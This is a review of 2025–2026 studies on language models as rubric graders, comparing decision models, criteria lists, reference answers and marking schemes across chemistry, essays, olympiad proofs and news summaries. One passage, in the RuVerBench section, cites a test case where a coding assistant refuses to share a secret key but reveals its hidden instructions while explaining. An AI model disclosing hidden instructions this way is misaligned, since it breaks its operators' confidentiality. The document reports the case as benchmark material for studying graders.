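In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch gave several graders the same criteria and compared their verdicts with human ones (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*). Three were fast, cheap language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They also tested Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. In October they added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. Every grader judged 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven public benchmarks.

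The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label on five of the nine test sets. The language models judged one criterion at a time.

| Test set | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (yes or no) | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| HealthBench (yes or no) | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| ELLIPSE (levels) | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
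| HelpSteer2 (levels) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| LFQA (mostly levels) | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 |

RiceChem contains students' answers to college chemistry questions, and its criteria check whether an answer makes particular points. HealthBench contains chatbot replies about health. The graders got roughly a fifth to a third of the verdicts wrong on these two sets. The best grader on RiceChem got slightly under a fifth wrong.

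Some of the RiceChem errors probably come from how the teaching assistants applied the criteria. In the earlier *Autorubric* tests, Rao and Callison-Burch showed Gemini 3 Flash five marked answers, which raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. An older, much smaller model that other researchers trained on marked RiceChem answers reached 86.8%. Marked answers seem to contain information about the assistants' standards that the written criteria don't.

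The graders did worse on scales with several levels, although exact matches are also harder to get when there are more options. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners scored for traits such as grammar and vocabulary, a single human rater matched the average of the others 51.4% of the time, while Jev and the three language models matched it between 13.4% and 29.8% of the time. On HelpSteer2, which rates chatbot replies, always giving the best fixed level would have scored 60.0%, more than Jev or any of the language models. On LFQA, no grader was significantly more accurate than a rule that looked only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer.

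The AI graders were too strict on the ELLIPSE essays. Human raters put 36.3% of their marks at the top two levels, while Jev and the language models each put at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the criteria texts left out. For instance, the top level for grammar was labeled "native-like", and a rater used to learners' essays may award it more readily than someone who reads the label literally. They came up with this explanation after seeing the errors and haven't tested it. It also doesn't fit the Decider, which came close to the raters' 36.3% in one of its settings.

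Each decision model was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and both were far cheaper. Jev judged everything for about 6 cents, while Luna cost $1.84 and Gemini $20.59.

Graders do much better when people have cleaned up the criteria first. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-labelled criteria for work by AI agents. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern records of coding sessions. The records average about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), seven times the length of the reports. The researchers removed criteria that were matters of taste, combined several conditions or couldn't be checked from the evidence. About 6% of the source criteria were ambiguous or unverifiable.

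On the research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy, 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5% against the final labels. On the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was the best grader at 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for the annotators. Most other models scored much lower on coding, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from 89.8% on reports to 74.0%.

The type of criterion mattered here too. On reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% for format and 86.4% for logic. The researchers found two common mistakes, which were accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, a user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant refused but revealed a hidden instruction while explaining why. The criterion was that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The grader passed the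 response because refusing to share the key was right, even though the criterion was clearly about the hidden instructions.

### When graders make the same mistakes

If different graders made unrelated mistakes, a user could run several and take the majority verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how far the mistakes overlap by taking Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven test sets with levels, 84 in total. The three language models gave 252 verdicts, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have repeated it. The figure for the Decider's most confident errors was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

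Some of these errors are debatable. In test sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The graders may sometimes have agreed on a defensible mark that a small majority of raters rejected. But the graders also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

RuVerBench seems to suggest the opposite. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on average for reports and 20.6% for coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that strong graders aren't interchangeable. On coding sessions, for example, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

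The two results are more compatible than they look. If two graders each got 8% of the verdicts wrong independently, they would share only about 4% of their combined errors, so a 16.1% overlap is well above chance. RuVerBench also counts all errors, on criteria with fairly definite answers, whereas the 96.0% covers only the most confident errors, mostly on items people disagreed on.

Combining graders therefore has limited benefits. In the September comparison, a panel that took the median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member. Asking one model several times reduces random errors, and on RuVerBench most of that gain came within three to five votes. But repeated votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

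### One item at a time or the whole list at once?

Judging each criterion in a separate call should stop the verdict on one from affecting the next, but it also requires sending the response again for every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three language models with separate calls and with the criteria judged together, and both methods gave a verdict on every criterion.

Reading the whole list made little difference on RiceChem. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 0.9 points and raised Gemini's by 0.7 and DeepSeek's by 2.2, but none of these changes was significant. On HealthBench, no model changed by more than about half a point. The clearest effect was on the ELLIPSE essays, where accuracy rose by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. Seeing all the traits together may have helped them place an essay on the scale, though DeepSeek didn't improve. On LFQA, Luna's accuracy fell by 5.3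 points. Whole-list grading cut the cost by 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek.

These lists were short, with about seven criteria per answer on RiceChem and two on HealthBench, and the chemistry answers average only 120 words. Longer material can change the result. On part of RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues gave six models several criteria per call. The effect was small and mixed for research reports, but for coding sessions every model lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by ten points or more.

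A grader that can go back to the evidence seems to handle many criteria at once better. Gandalf can reopen a file whenever a criterion requires it, while the RuVerBench graders had to judge every criterion from one reading of a very long record. Gandalf's F1 score was 0.858 with 64 criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with 4. Going from 16 to 4 nearly tripled the cost, from $25.72 to $71.85, without improving the score.

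### What "simpler" means in RAND's report

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using expert-written criteria. The simplest, called the single rubric, puts the experts' whole rubric into one call and asks for one score. The list-of-items method makes a separate call for each item and adds up the yes answers. In criteria decomposition, a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail. The last method uses a program called DSPy to tune the grading instructions on artificial examples.

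The researchers tested the methods on 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, the records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, and 596 responses to harmful requests. The graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all well behind current models. The table averages each method's error over the five graders. An error of 0.1 means the grader's marks differed from the experts' by an average of a tenth of the scale. A dash means they didn't run that method on the data.

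| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.168 | 0.058 | 0.119 |
| List of items | – | 0.146 | 0.092 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 | – | – | 0.257 |
| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.182 | 0.117 | 0.454 |
| DSPy tuning | 0.258 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.205 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on everything except biology. All five methods used criteria, so "simpler" here means using the experts' criteria as written, in one call. The single rubric for biology included the experts' list for each question, with up to 22 items.

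Dev and colleagues highlight that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares their graders with weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and an open model called Prometheus, which also used the single rubric. It measures the advantage of a better model, so the table is more useful for comparing the methods.

Separate calls helped weaker graders with the biology lists. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, and both mini models improved slightly. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.120 to 0.144, and GPT-4o also got slightly worse. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. For the DNA orders, all five graders did better with a single call. Dev and colleagues recommend using the single rubric by default and trying separate calls for small models or long lists.

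The poor results for decomposition and metaprompting may be due more to the rewriting than to detailed criteria in general. On harmful requests, metaprompting raised the average error from 0.119 to 0.454, even though the model started from the experts' rubric. Decomposition split up the judgment and also replaced the experts' wording, so either change could have contributed to its poor results.

### One scale, three very different marks

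Even experts who share a scale and a reference answer can disagree completely about a mark. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers to law questions. All of them had the question, the official marking scale and the reference answer. On that scale, an answer with a correct conclusion gets 0–1 points if its reasoning is unusable, 5–6 if acceptable, 7–8 if good and 9–10 if very good.

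One answer, C1, concerned a company's liability when a director's authority is in question. The candidate reached the right conclusions and discussed good faith, but never cited Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that is decisive in the reference answer. One examiner gave the answer 1 point, and the other two gave it 7 and 8. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6.

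All six noticed the missing section, so none lacked the relevant knowledge, but they disagreed about how much the omission mattered. The strict examiner thought it made the reasoning unusable, while the other two thought the candidate had covered the substance. The scale doesn't define "unusable" or "good" precisely enough to settle the disagreement.

The examiners disagreed over the same omission in two more answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works for more than two graders. On all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The sample is small, but nearly all of the gap between the examiners and the models came from one question that the scale did not settle.

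The models' closer agreement doesn't make their marks correct. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 points on the disputed answers, and the researchers count these as siding with the two lenient examiners. That definition is loose, since a mark of 5.5 for C1 is still lower than either lenient examiner's. No model consistently gave marks as low as the strict examiner's. Anyone who chose a grader for its agreement with the average examiner would probably get the more lenient reading without deliberately choosing it.

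The scale and the reference answer did settle other matters. Alpha among the three models fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when the researchers withheld the scale, and to 0.47 when they withheld the reference answer instead. Neither the scale nor the reference answer specified how many points to deduct for a missing citation. A criterion such as "an answer that applies the exception without citing Section 1023/1 earns at most 6 points" would do so, but the examiners would first have to agree on the number.

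## Which helps more when both are tried on the same answers?

A marking scheme can specify how many points to deduct for an omission, which a reference answer doesn't do. A scheme should therefore help a grader more than a reference answer when responses earn partial credit, provided the experts would award the points in the same way.

Comparing reference answers with criteria lists requires the same graders and the same responses for both, because a difference in results between separate experiments may have other causes.

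### Four ways to grade 435 proofs

Ma and colleagues graded mathematical proofs with the reference, with the marking scheme, with both and with neither. They took 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem, and experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. At least two experts marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Most of the proofs were weak, with an average mark of about 2.4.

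Six models then graded every proof under each condition. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, so lower is better.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
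| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

All six graders did better with the scheme alone than with the reference alone. The reference lowered the error by 0.11 to 0.63 points, and the scheme lowered it by 0.61 to 1.54. The margins of error on these figures are 0.12 to 0.26 points, so the scheme's advantage is clear for four graders and less certain for o3 and o4-mini. Adding the reference to the scheme helped o3, but the other five graders had a larger error with both than with the scheme alone.

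A grader that gave every proof 0 would have been off by about 2.4 points on average, because that was the average mark. With neither the reference nor the scheme, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had a larger average error than that. DeepSeek-R1's error was still larger with the reference, but the scheme brought it close to the errors of Gemini and o4-mini.

Ma and colleagues also tried two openly available models. Qwen3-235B followed the main pattern, with errors of 2.631, 1.860, 1.351 and 1.531 in the order of the table's columns. Llama 3.1 70B's error fell from 3.945 to about 3.2 with the reference, the scheme or both, which is still worse than giving every proof 0.

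The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the material it receives. That holds for GPT-4o, which was less accurate with the marking scheme than o3 was with no material, but not for DeepSeek-R1. The scheme reduced DeepSeek-R1's error by 1.54 points, more than the 1.32-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o with no material. On Krumdick and colleagues' questions, a small grader with a reference answer could beat a much larger one without it, but a grader with a marking scheme still has to follow the proof to see whether it establishes each step.

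### Weak proofs that look strong

Most of the improvement came from weak proofs. Ma and colleagues compared the marks o3 gave with neither a reference answer nor a criteria list to the marks it gave with both. In over 60% of cases, o3 gave a higher mark without them. On proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points, o3 without them overscored by an average of 1.7 points. On proofs that experts had given 5 to 7, o3 gave an average of 0.8 points more with them than without.

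Any unreliable grader would show some of this pattern, since it can only mark a proof that deserves 0 too high and one that deserves 7 too low. But individual cases suggest that o3 was also reacting to how the proofs looked. Without the reference and the scheme, o3 called a proof for a 2022 Putnam problem essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With them, it noticed that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. The researchers read the 20 proofs on which the two versions disagreed most, all by at least four points, and found that 80% looked sophisticated but contained a basic logical error.

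A marking scheme may prevent this better than a reference because it also lists what earns little or nothing. In the scheme for the polynomial problem from the 2025 US olympiad, a proof that only states theorems or works through specific examples gets no credit, and one that stops after the second of the four steps gets at most 3 points. The reference solution sets no such limits. A grader that has only the reference can recognize that a weak proof is incomplete, but it has to decide for itself how much credit the correct remarks deserve.

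The overscoring was also large on problems that o3 couldn't solve, averaging 1.4 points for the unanchored grader where o3's own proof had earned 2 points or less. This fits the low agreement that Krumdick and colleagues found on questions a grader had failed. However, the other two models probably wrote weak proofs for these problems too, so the result doesn't show whether the grader overscored because it couldn't solve the problems or because it overscores weak proofs in general.

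The gain comes mostly from weak proofs, so it is larger when most proofs are weak. The researchers had two small models attempt 36 of the problems, and about 70% of their proofs earned 0 points. Across all their proofs, o3's error was 1.764 without a reference answer or criteria list and 0.486 with both. The experts' average mark was 0.85, so o3 with neither aid was about twice as far from the experts' marks as a grader that gave every proof 0.

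### Why the reference made five graders worse

The signed errors show why adding a reference to the scheme could do harm. When Ma and colleagues added one, all six graders became more generous, by between 0.31 and 0.82 points on average. With the scheme alone, o3 had been too strict by 0.38 points, and with the reference its average mark almost exactly matched the experts'. GPT-4o had already been too generous by 1.00 point, and became too generous by 1.82. GPT-5 went from 0.18 points too low to 0.30 too high, and its mean absolute error barely changed.

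It isn't clear why a reference would make graders more generous. Graders may give credit to an answer because it resembles the reference, even where its argument fails. Even when o3 had both a reference and a marking scheme, the researchers found that it gave high marks to some proofs that were organised like the marking scheme but rested on a false central claim.

Adding the reference harmed the ordering of the proofs less than it harmed the marks. Ma and colleagues measured ordering with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the grader puts a problem's proofs in the same order as the experts and −1 when it reverses them. Adding the reference to the scheme raised tau for o3, Gemini and GPT-4o and lowered it slightly for the other three. For GPT-4o it rose from 0.38 to 0.48, even though the marks became much less accurate. These figures are rough because each problem had only three proofs, but they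 suggest that supplying both the reference and the scheme is less risky for someone who wants to rank responses than for someone who needs accurate marks.

For o3, tau was almost the same with the reference alone (0.481) as with the scheme alone (0.477). The scheme's advantage was therefore in how many points o3 gave, and hardly at all in how well it told better proofs from worse ones.

Instructions can also raise or lower all the marks. The researchers gave three graders both anchors and told them either to accept valid alternative approaches or to follow the scheme literally and penalise any deviation. Strict instructions lowered the average mark by 0.30 to 0.37 points. Error fell for the two graders that had been too generous, from 1.342 to 1.231 for Gemini and from 1.367 to 1.266 for o4-mini, but rose from 0.964 to 1.095 for o3, which had been about right.

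Ma and colleagues interpret this as a difference in ability, where a strong model can recognise an unfamiliar argument as equivalent to a step in the scheme, while weaker models need firmer guidance. But the weaker two probably didn't judge the proofs any better, only less generously, because strict instructions made the ordering slightly worse for all three graders. Both were also still slightly less accurate than with the scheme alone.

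More recent models show a similar effect on other tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the grading prompts of ten reasoning models that judged whether answers were accurate. The graders' accuracy rarely changed much, but detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. This can happen if a stricter grader catches more wrong answers but also rejects more correct ones. Changing the model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points.

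### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

Ma and colleagues also tested whether better grading leads to better choices. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. Different graders then scored the proofs, and the researchers checked what mark the experts had given the proof each grader ranked first.

Always choosing the best available proof would have averaged 4.62 points. The researchers' best grader, which took the median of five o3 runs with both anchors, chose proofs that averaged 4.14. An o3 grader that could only call a proof correct or incorrect chose proofs that averaged 2.48. Much of that difference may come from the best grader's finer scale, because a grader with only two verdicts can't choose between proofs that get the same verdict.

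Among the graders that used the full scale, those with both the reference and the scheme chose best, followed by the one with only the reference and then the one with neither. Adding the scheme to the reference therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't show which would be better alone because no grader had only the scheme.

The best grader, which needed 80 runs per problem, also beat methods that compared proofs in pairs, including one that made all 120 possible comparisons.

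### How much depends on sharing the experts' scheme?

The experiment favours the marking scheme because the experts had used the same one. The test with newly generated schemes gives a rough idea of the size of this advantage. Adding the experts' scheme to the reference had reduced o3's error from 1.330 to 0.964 points. Adding a new scheme written with the same prompt reduced it to 1.156 when Gemini wrote the scheme and 1.196 when o3 did. The new schemes therefore gave only 48% and 37% of the original gain.

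With Gemini's new schemes instead of the experts', o3 mainly became less accurate in the number of points it gave. It ordered the proofs about equally well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.515 compared with 0.502 for the experts' schemes. Two reasonable schemes for the same solution can agree on which steps matter and still divide the points differently, and only one of them will match the experts' marks.

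The researchers tried the new schemes only together with the reference, so they didn't directly test whether an independent scheme alone would beat a reference alone. If replacing the experts' scheme also raised o3's error by about 0.2 points without the reference, its error with the new scheme alone would be about 1.27, hardly better than the 1.330 with the reference alone. The experts' scheme had beaten the reference by 0.77 points for Gemini and 1.44 for DeepSeek-R1, so the same increase in error would leave most of their lead. The scheme's advantage is therefore probably real for weaker graders and may be small for the strongest.

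### Proofs with planted errors

A later experiment found a smaller benefit from supplying both a reference answer and a criteria list. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. They chose each error so that the marking scheme would deduct a certain number of points for it. Two annotators graded the resulting 48 proofs and agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76.

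The researchers tested 14 graders with both the reference and the scheme, and with neither, but didn't test either one alone. Without them, no grader scored above 0.53, even when the researchers took the most common mark from 16 runs. With both, every grader stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. The average gain was only 0.06, even though the graders had the same scheme that the researchers had used to decide how many marks to deduct for each error.

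The gain may be small partly because Ospanov and colleagues made the faulty proofs from the reference solutions, so most of the text matched apart from the planted errors. Without a reference or a criteria list, the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the proofs 0.4 and 0.6 points too low on average. With both, they scored them 1.3 and 1.2 points too high, and their mean absolute error hardly changed. One version of DeepSeek V3.2 went from 2.8 points too low to 2.1 points too high.

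In Ma and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, models wrote the proofs from scratch, and the material mostly lowered the marks. A weak proof there usually differed from the reference, which gave the grader a sign of a possible error. When a proof differs from the reference only in one wrong line, a grader that relies on resemblance will probably miss the error.

Four of the 14 graders agreed less with the experts when given the material. The table gives their average weighted kappa for a single run.

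| Grader | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.455 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.448 | 0.287 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.372 | 0.282 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.175 | 0.076 |

Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made up details instead. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi-K2.5 is a large model. When given the material, all four graders marked the proofs too high, by 1.5 to 2.9 points on average. The test used only 48 proofs from six problems, so the smaller differences between graders may be due to chance.

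Some of the loss seems to come from how the graders use the material. The researchers also built MABGrader, a system that has a model write an argument for each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges how fair those marks are, focusing on the most promising ones. With the same reference and scheme, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.46 under a majority vote using Ma and colleagues' prompt and 0.63 with MABGrader. Its overscoring fell from 1.33 points to 0.34. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was already the best grader at 0.66, didn't improve.

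### Outside mathematics

For open-ended tasks, the order is the same but the differences are smaller. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) used BiGGen-Bench, which has nine kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and reasoning. People had written detailed criteria for the tasks, including what earns each score from 1 to 5. The reference was a response that deserved a 5. The table gives the correlation between each grader's scores and human scores, using the average of five runs.

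| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Criteria only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.346 | 0.555 | 0.581 | 0.641 |

The criteria helped both graders slightly more than the reference did, by 0.047 for GPT-4o and 0.026 for Llama. Differences this small could easily disappear on another set of tasks. Even without the task's own criteria, the prompt told the grader to consider general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so the experiment shows what detailed criteria add to generic ones.

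The reference answer and the criteria list also give a grader some of the same information. For GPT-4o, the reference alone raised the correlation by 0.104 and the criteria alone by 0.151. Using both would have raised it by 0.255 if they supplied entirely different information, but the actual gain was 0.179. For Llama, the separate gains add up to 0.444, and the combined gain was 0.295. Adding the reference when a grader already had the criteria raised the correlation by only 0.028 for GPT-4o and 0.060 for Llama.

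Unlike most of the proof graders, these two did best with both a reference answer and a criteria list. The two results don't necessarily conflict. The reference might have raised all the scores here too, and a correlation wouldn't show that.

Yamauchi and colleagues also found that the graders agreed with people about as well when the criteria described only the lowest and highest scores as when they described all five. Asking GPT-4o to reason in writing made no real difference when it had the criteria, but it raised the correlation with human scores from 0.422 to 0.487 when GPT-4o had neither criteria nor a reference answer. With the criteria, GPT-4o may have had less to work out about what to look for.

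An older experiment found the reference answer more useful than the criteria. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open model to grade long responses by imitating GPT-4. They argued that a grader given neither aid has to decide what matters in a response, work out what a good answer would be, and judge the response against both. Criteria remove the first task, and a reference answer removes the second.

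Researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter grader without the reference answer or without the criteria, and measured how well each version's scores correlated with GPT-4's. On a test that used the same criteria as the training data, the correlation was 0.860 with both, 0.837 without the criteria and 0.642 without the reference. On criteria that the grader hadn't seen in training, it was 0.847 with both, 0.745 without the criteria and 0.626 without the reference.

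How general the criteria were probably explains much of the difference. In the training data, each criteria list applied to 20 different instructions, so it could describe a quality such as formality but couldn't state the answer to any one question. Only the reference was specific to the question. For Vicuna Bench, an outside test, the researchers wrote separate criteria for each of the 80 questions. There, removing the criteria lowered the correlation about as much as removing the reference, from 0.457 to 0.355 and 0.349 respectively.

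GPT-4 also wrote the training responses, aiming each at a particular score, and the reference was another of its responses, aimed at a 5. A grader could therefore learn a lot from how closely a response resembled the reference. None of these figures measures how well the grader agreed with people, because GPT-4 supplied all the scores.

### When the criteria come from the reference

A criteria list often depends on a reference answer. Ma and colleagues' marking schemes came from the reference solutions, so their comparison is between the full solution and an edited version that assigns points to the important steps. A scheme written without a solution may not work as well. Ospanov and colleagues describe writing a good scheme without a reference as a difficult and unsolved problem.

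References can also be based on criteria. For Vicuna Bench, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reference from the question and their criteria. Removing the criteria from the grader's prompt therefore doesn't remove all of their influence, because the reference was written to meet them.

If a criteria list contains the same information as the reference, any difference in grading must come from the list's form. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this more directly by giving every grader the reference. Each grader decided whether the reference supported a response fully, partly or not at all, and a response that left something out counted as partly supported. One grader judged the response as a whole, using general criteria such as correctness and completeness. A second split the response into claims and checked each against the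 reference. A third split the reference into claims and checked whether the response covered each one, which amounts to making a criteria list from the reference and applying it. A fourth split both the response and the reference into claims.

For example, one question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. The response gives only the first date. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the response into claims, it found the date in the reference and called the response fully supported. When it split the reference instead, it found that the second date was missing from the response and called the response partly supported, the correct label under Zhang's rules.

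The table gives the percentage of correct labels on 400 responses to ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several answers.

| Grader | Whole response | Split the response | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0 | 56.5 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8 | 55.0 | 86.8 | 75.5 |

Splitting the reference worked best for all three graders and used 28–29% more tokens than judging the response as a whole. Half the responses were exact copies of the reference, and almost every version accepted them, so the differences come from the incomplete half. GPT-4.1 recognised 87% of the incomplete responses when it split the reference, but only 16% when it split the response, which produces a list of claims that omits whatever the response left out.

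The advantage of splitting the reference depended on the type of mistake. On TruthfulQA, the wrong responses were mostly common misconceptions, which contradicted the reference instead of omitting part of it, and every version was between 93.0% and 98.5% accurate. On QAMPARI, where the correct answer is a list of items, judging the whole response was over 99% accurate, and splitting the reference used 63–69% more tokens for almost no gain in accuracy.

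Zhang had also made the ASQA test especially suitable for a checklist by cutting the benchmark's list of answers in half and labelling the result incomplete. Zhang then labelled 60 responses from the three sets by hand and accepted nine that were originally labelled incomplete. One of these correctly answered a question about when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution (6 December 1865), but the reference also included when the amendment had passed earlier that year. Under the new labels, splitting the reference went from the most accurate version to the least accurate. Opus 4.6 agreed with 59 of the 60 original labels but only 50 of the new ones. The sample is small and had one annotator, but all nine changes concerned whether a correct answer must include everything in the reference.

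The same problem appeared when two Claude models wrote 100 new answers to ASQA questions. Zhang labelled all the full answers as supported without checking that they were complete. Graders that split the reference into a checklist accepted 19% to 36% of them, while graders that judged each answer as a whole accepted 30% to 74%. Some of the rejected answers probably left out something important. Others may have lacked only details that the reference happened to include, but the checklist counts both kinds of omission equally.

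## Does a reference answer help or mislead when many answers are acceptable?

A grader that treats the reference as complete can penalise a response for what it adds as well as for what it leaves out. This matters little when the answer is a single number, but two good summaries, essays or letters of advice may have little content in common.

Suppose a news article reports that a council will close a bridge for six months, that the repairs will cost £4 million and that a ferry will run in the meantime. The reference summary mentions only the closure and the ferry. One response adds that the repairs will cost £4 million, and another says £14 million. A grader needs the article to tell which figure is right. With only the reference, it will flag both figures if it counts every added detail as an error, and pass both if it flags only contradictions.

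### News summaries graded against another summary

Kumar and colleagues tested this on 310 news summaries from FRANK, a dataset that records whether each sentence of a summary is factually correct. Of the 632 sentences they used, 320 contained errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary for errors three times, and the researchers counted anything it flagged in at least one run. They gave Gemini the summary alone, or with a human-written reference summary, the original article, or both.

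| Material given with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

With the reference alone, the grader flagged about nine sentences in ten, whether or not they were correct. The article made the grader more accurate only by reducing false alarms, and the grader found slightly fewer errors than before. Adding the reference to the article brought back most of the false alarms. The grader caught about 28 more of the 320 faulty sentences but wrongly flagged about 122 more of the 312 correct ones.

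Kumar and colleagues explain that a summary can be faithful to the article and still choose different facts from the reference. A grader that has only the reference therefore marks a sentence like the one about the £4 million as unsupported. A grader that also has the article could look up the cost there, but the researchers suggest that it relies mainly on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article for the right passage. They didn't test this explanation. Their evidence is that the false-alarm rate with both texts was much closer to the rate with the reference alone than to the rate with the article alone.

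The individual percentages are less certain than the comparison. The grader wrote its complaints as free text, so a small language model decided which sentence each complaint was about, and no person checked its decisions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated this step on a sample, it accepted fewer complaints, but the drop was about the same with the article (19 percentage points) as without it (21). Counting a complaint if it appeared in any of three runs also increases false alarms in every condition. Two repeats of the conditions with a reference gave nearly the same balanced accuracy, but the result comes from one dataset and one grader.

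The three researchers work for a company called Hosho. They recorded predictions before most of their experiments. Of the 81 separate predictions they tested, 32 met their numerical targets and 50 were right about the direction. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from cybernetics, a theory of control systems, failed. The two predictions about reference summaries held. But the records are in a private repository, so outsiders can't check when the researchers wrote them.

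### Questions with one correct answer

The test on 500 pairs mentioned earlier used the HaluEval dataset, with one correct and one made-up answer per question. The same grader had higher balanced accuracy with the reference (0.919) than with the background knowledge the question draws on (0.852). The made-up answers give a fairer comparison because they don't repeat the reference. The grader caught only slightly more of them with the reference (88.2%) than with the background knowledge (85.0%). With both, its balanced accuracy was about 0.90, no better than with the reference alone.

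The grader was more accurate when it couldn't see the question. Given only the answer, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.790 and flagged 20% of the correct answers, compared with 0.645 and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the grader to generate its own answer and reject anything different. If so, a grader can be misled by a reference answer it produced itself. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may have contributed to the gap.

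Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it states the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. The results on the two datasets fit that conclusion, but the datasets also differ in response length and in how the researchers scored the grader. A stricter test would vary only the number of acceptable answers.

### The source document as an alternative

A grader checking whether a response is faithful to a text can be given the text itself. Kumar and colleagues had three graders judge 1,100 claims drawn from eleven datasets. The graders' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive grader, cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it did much worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

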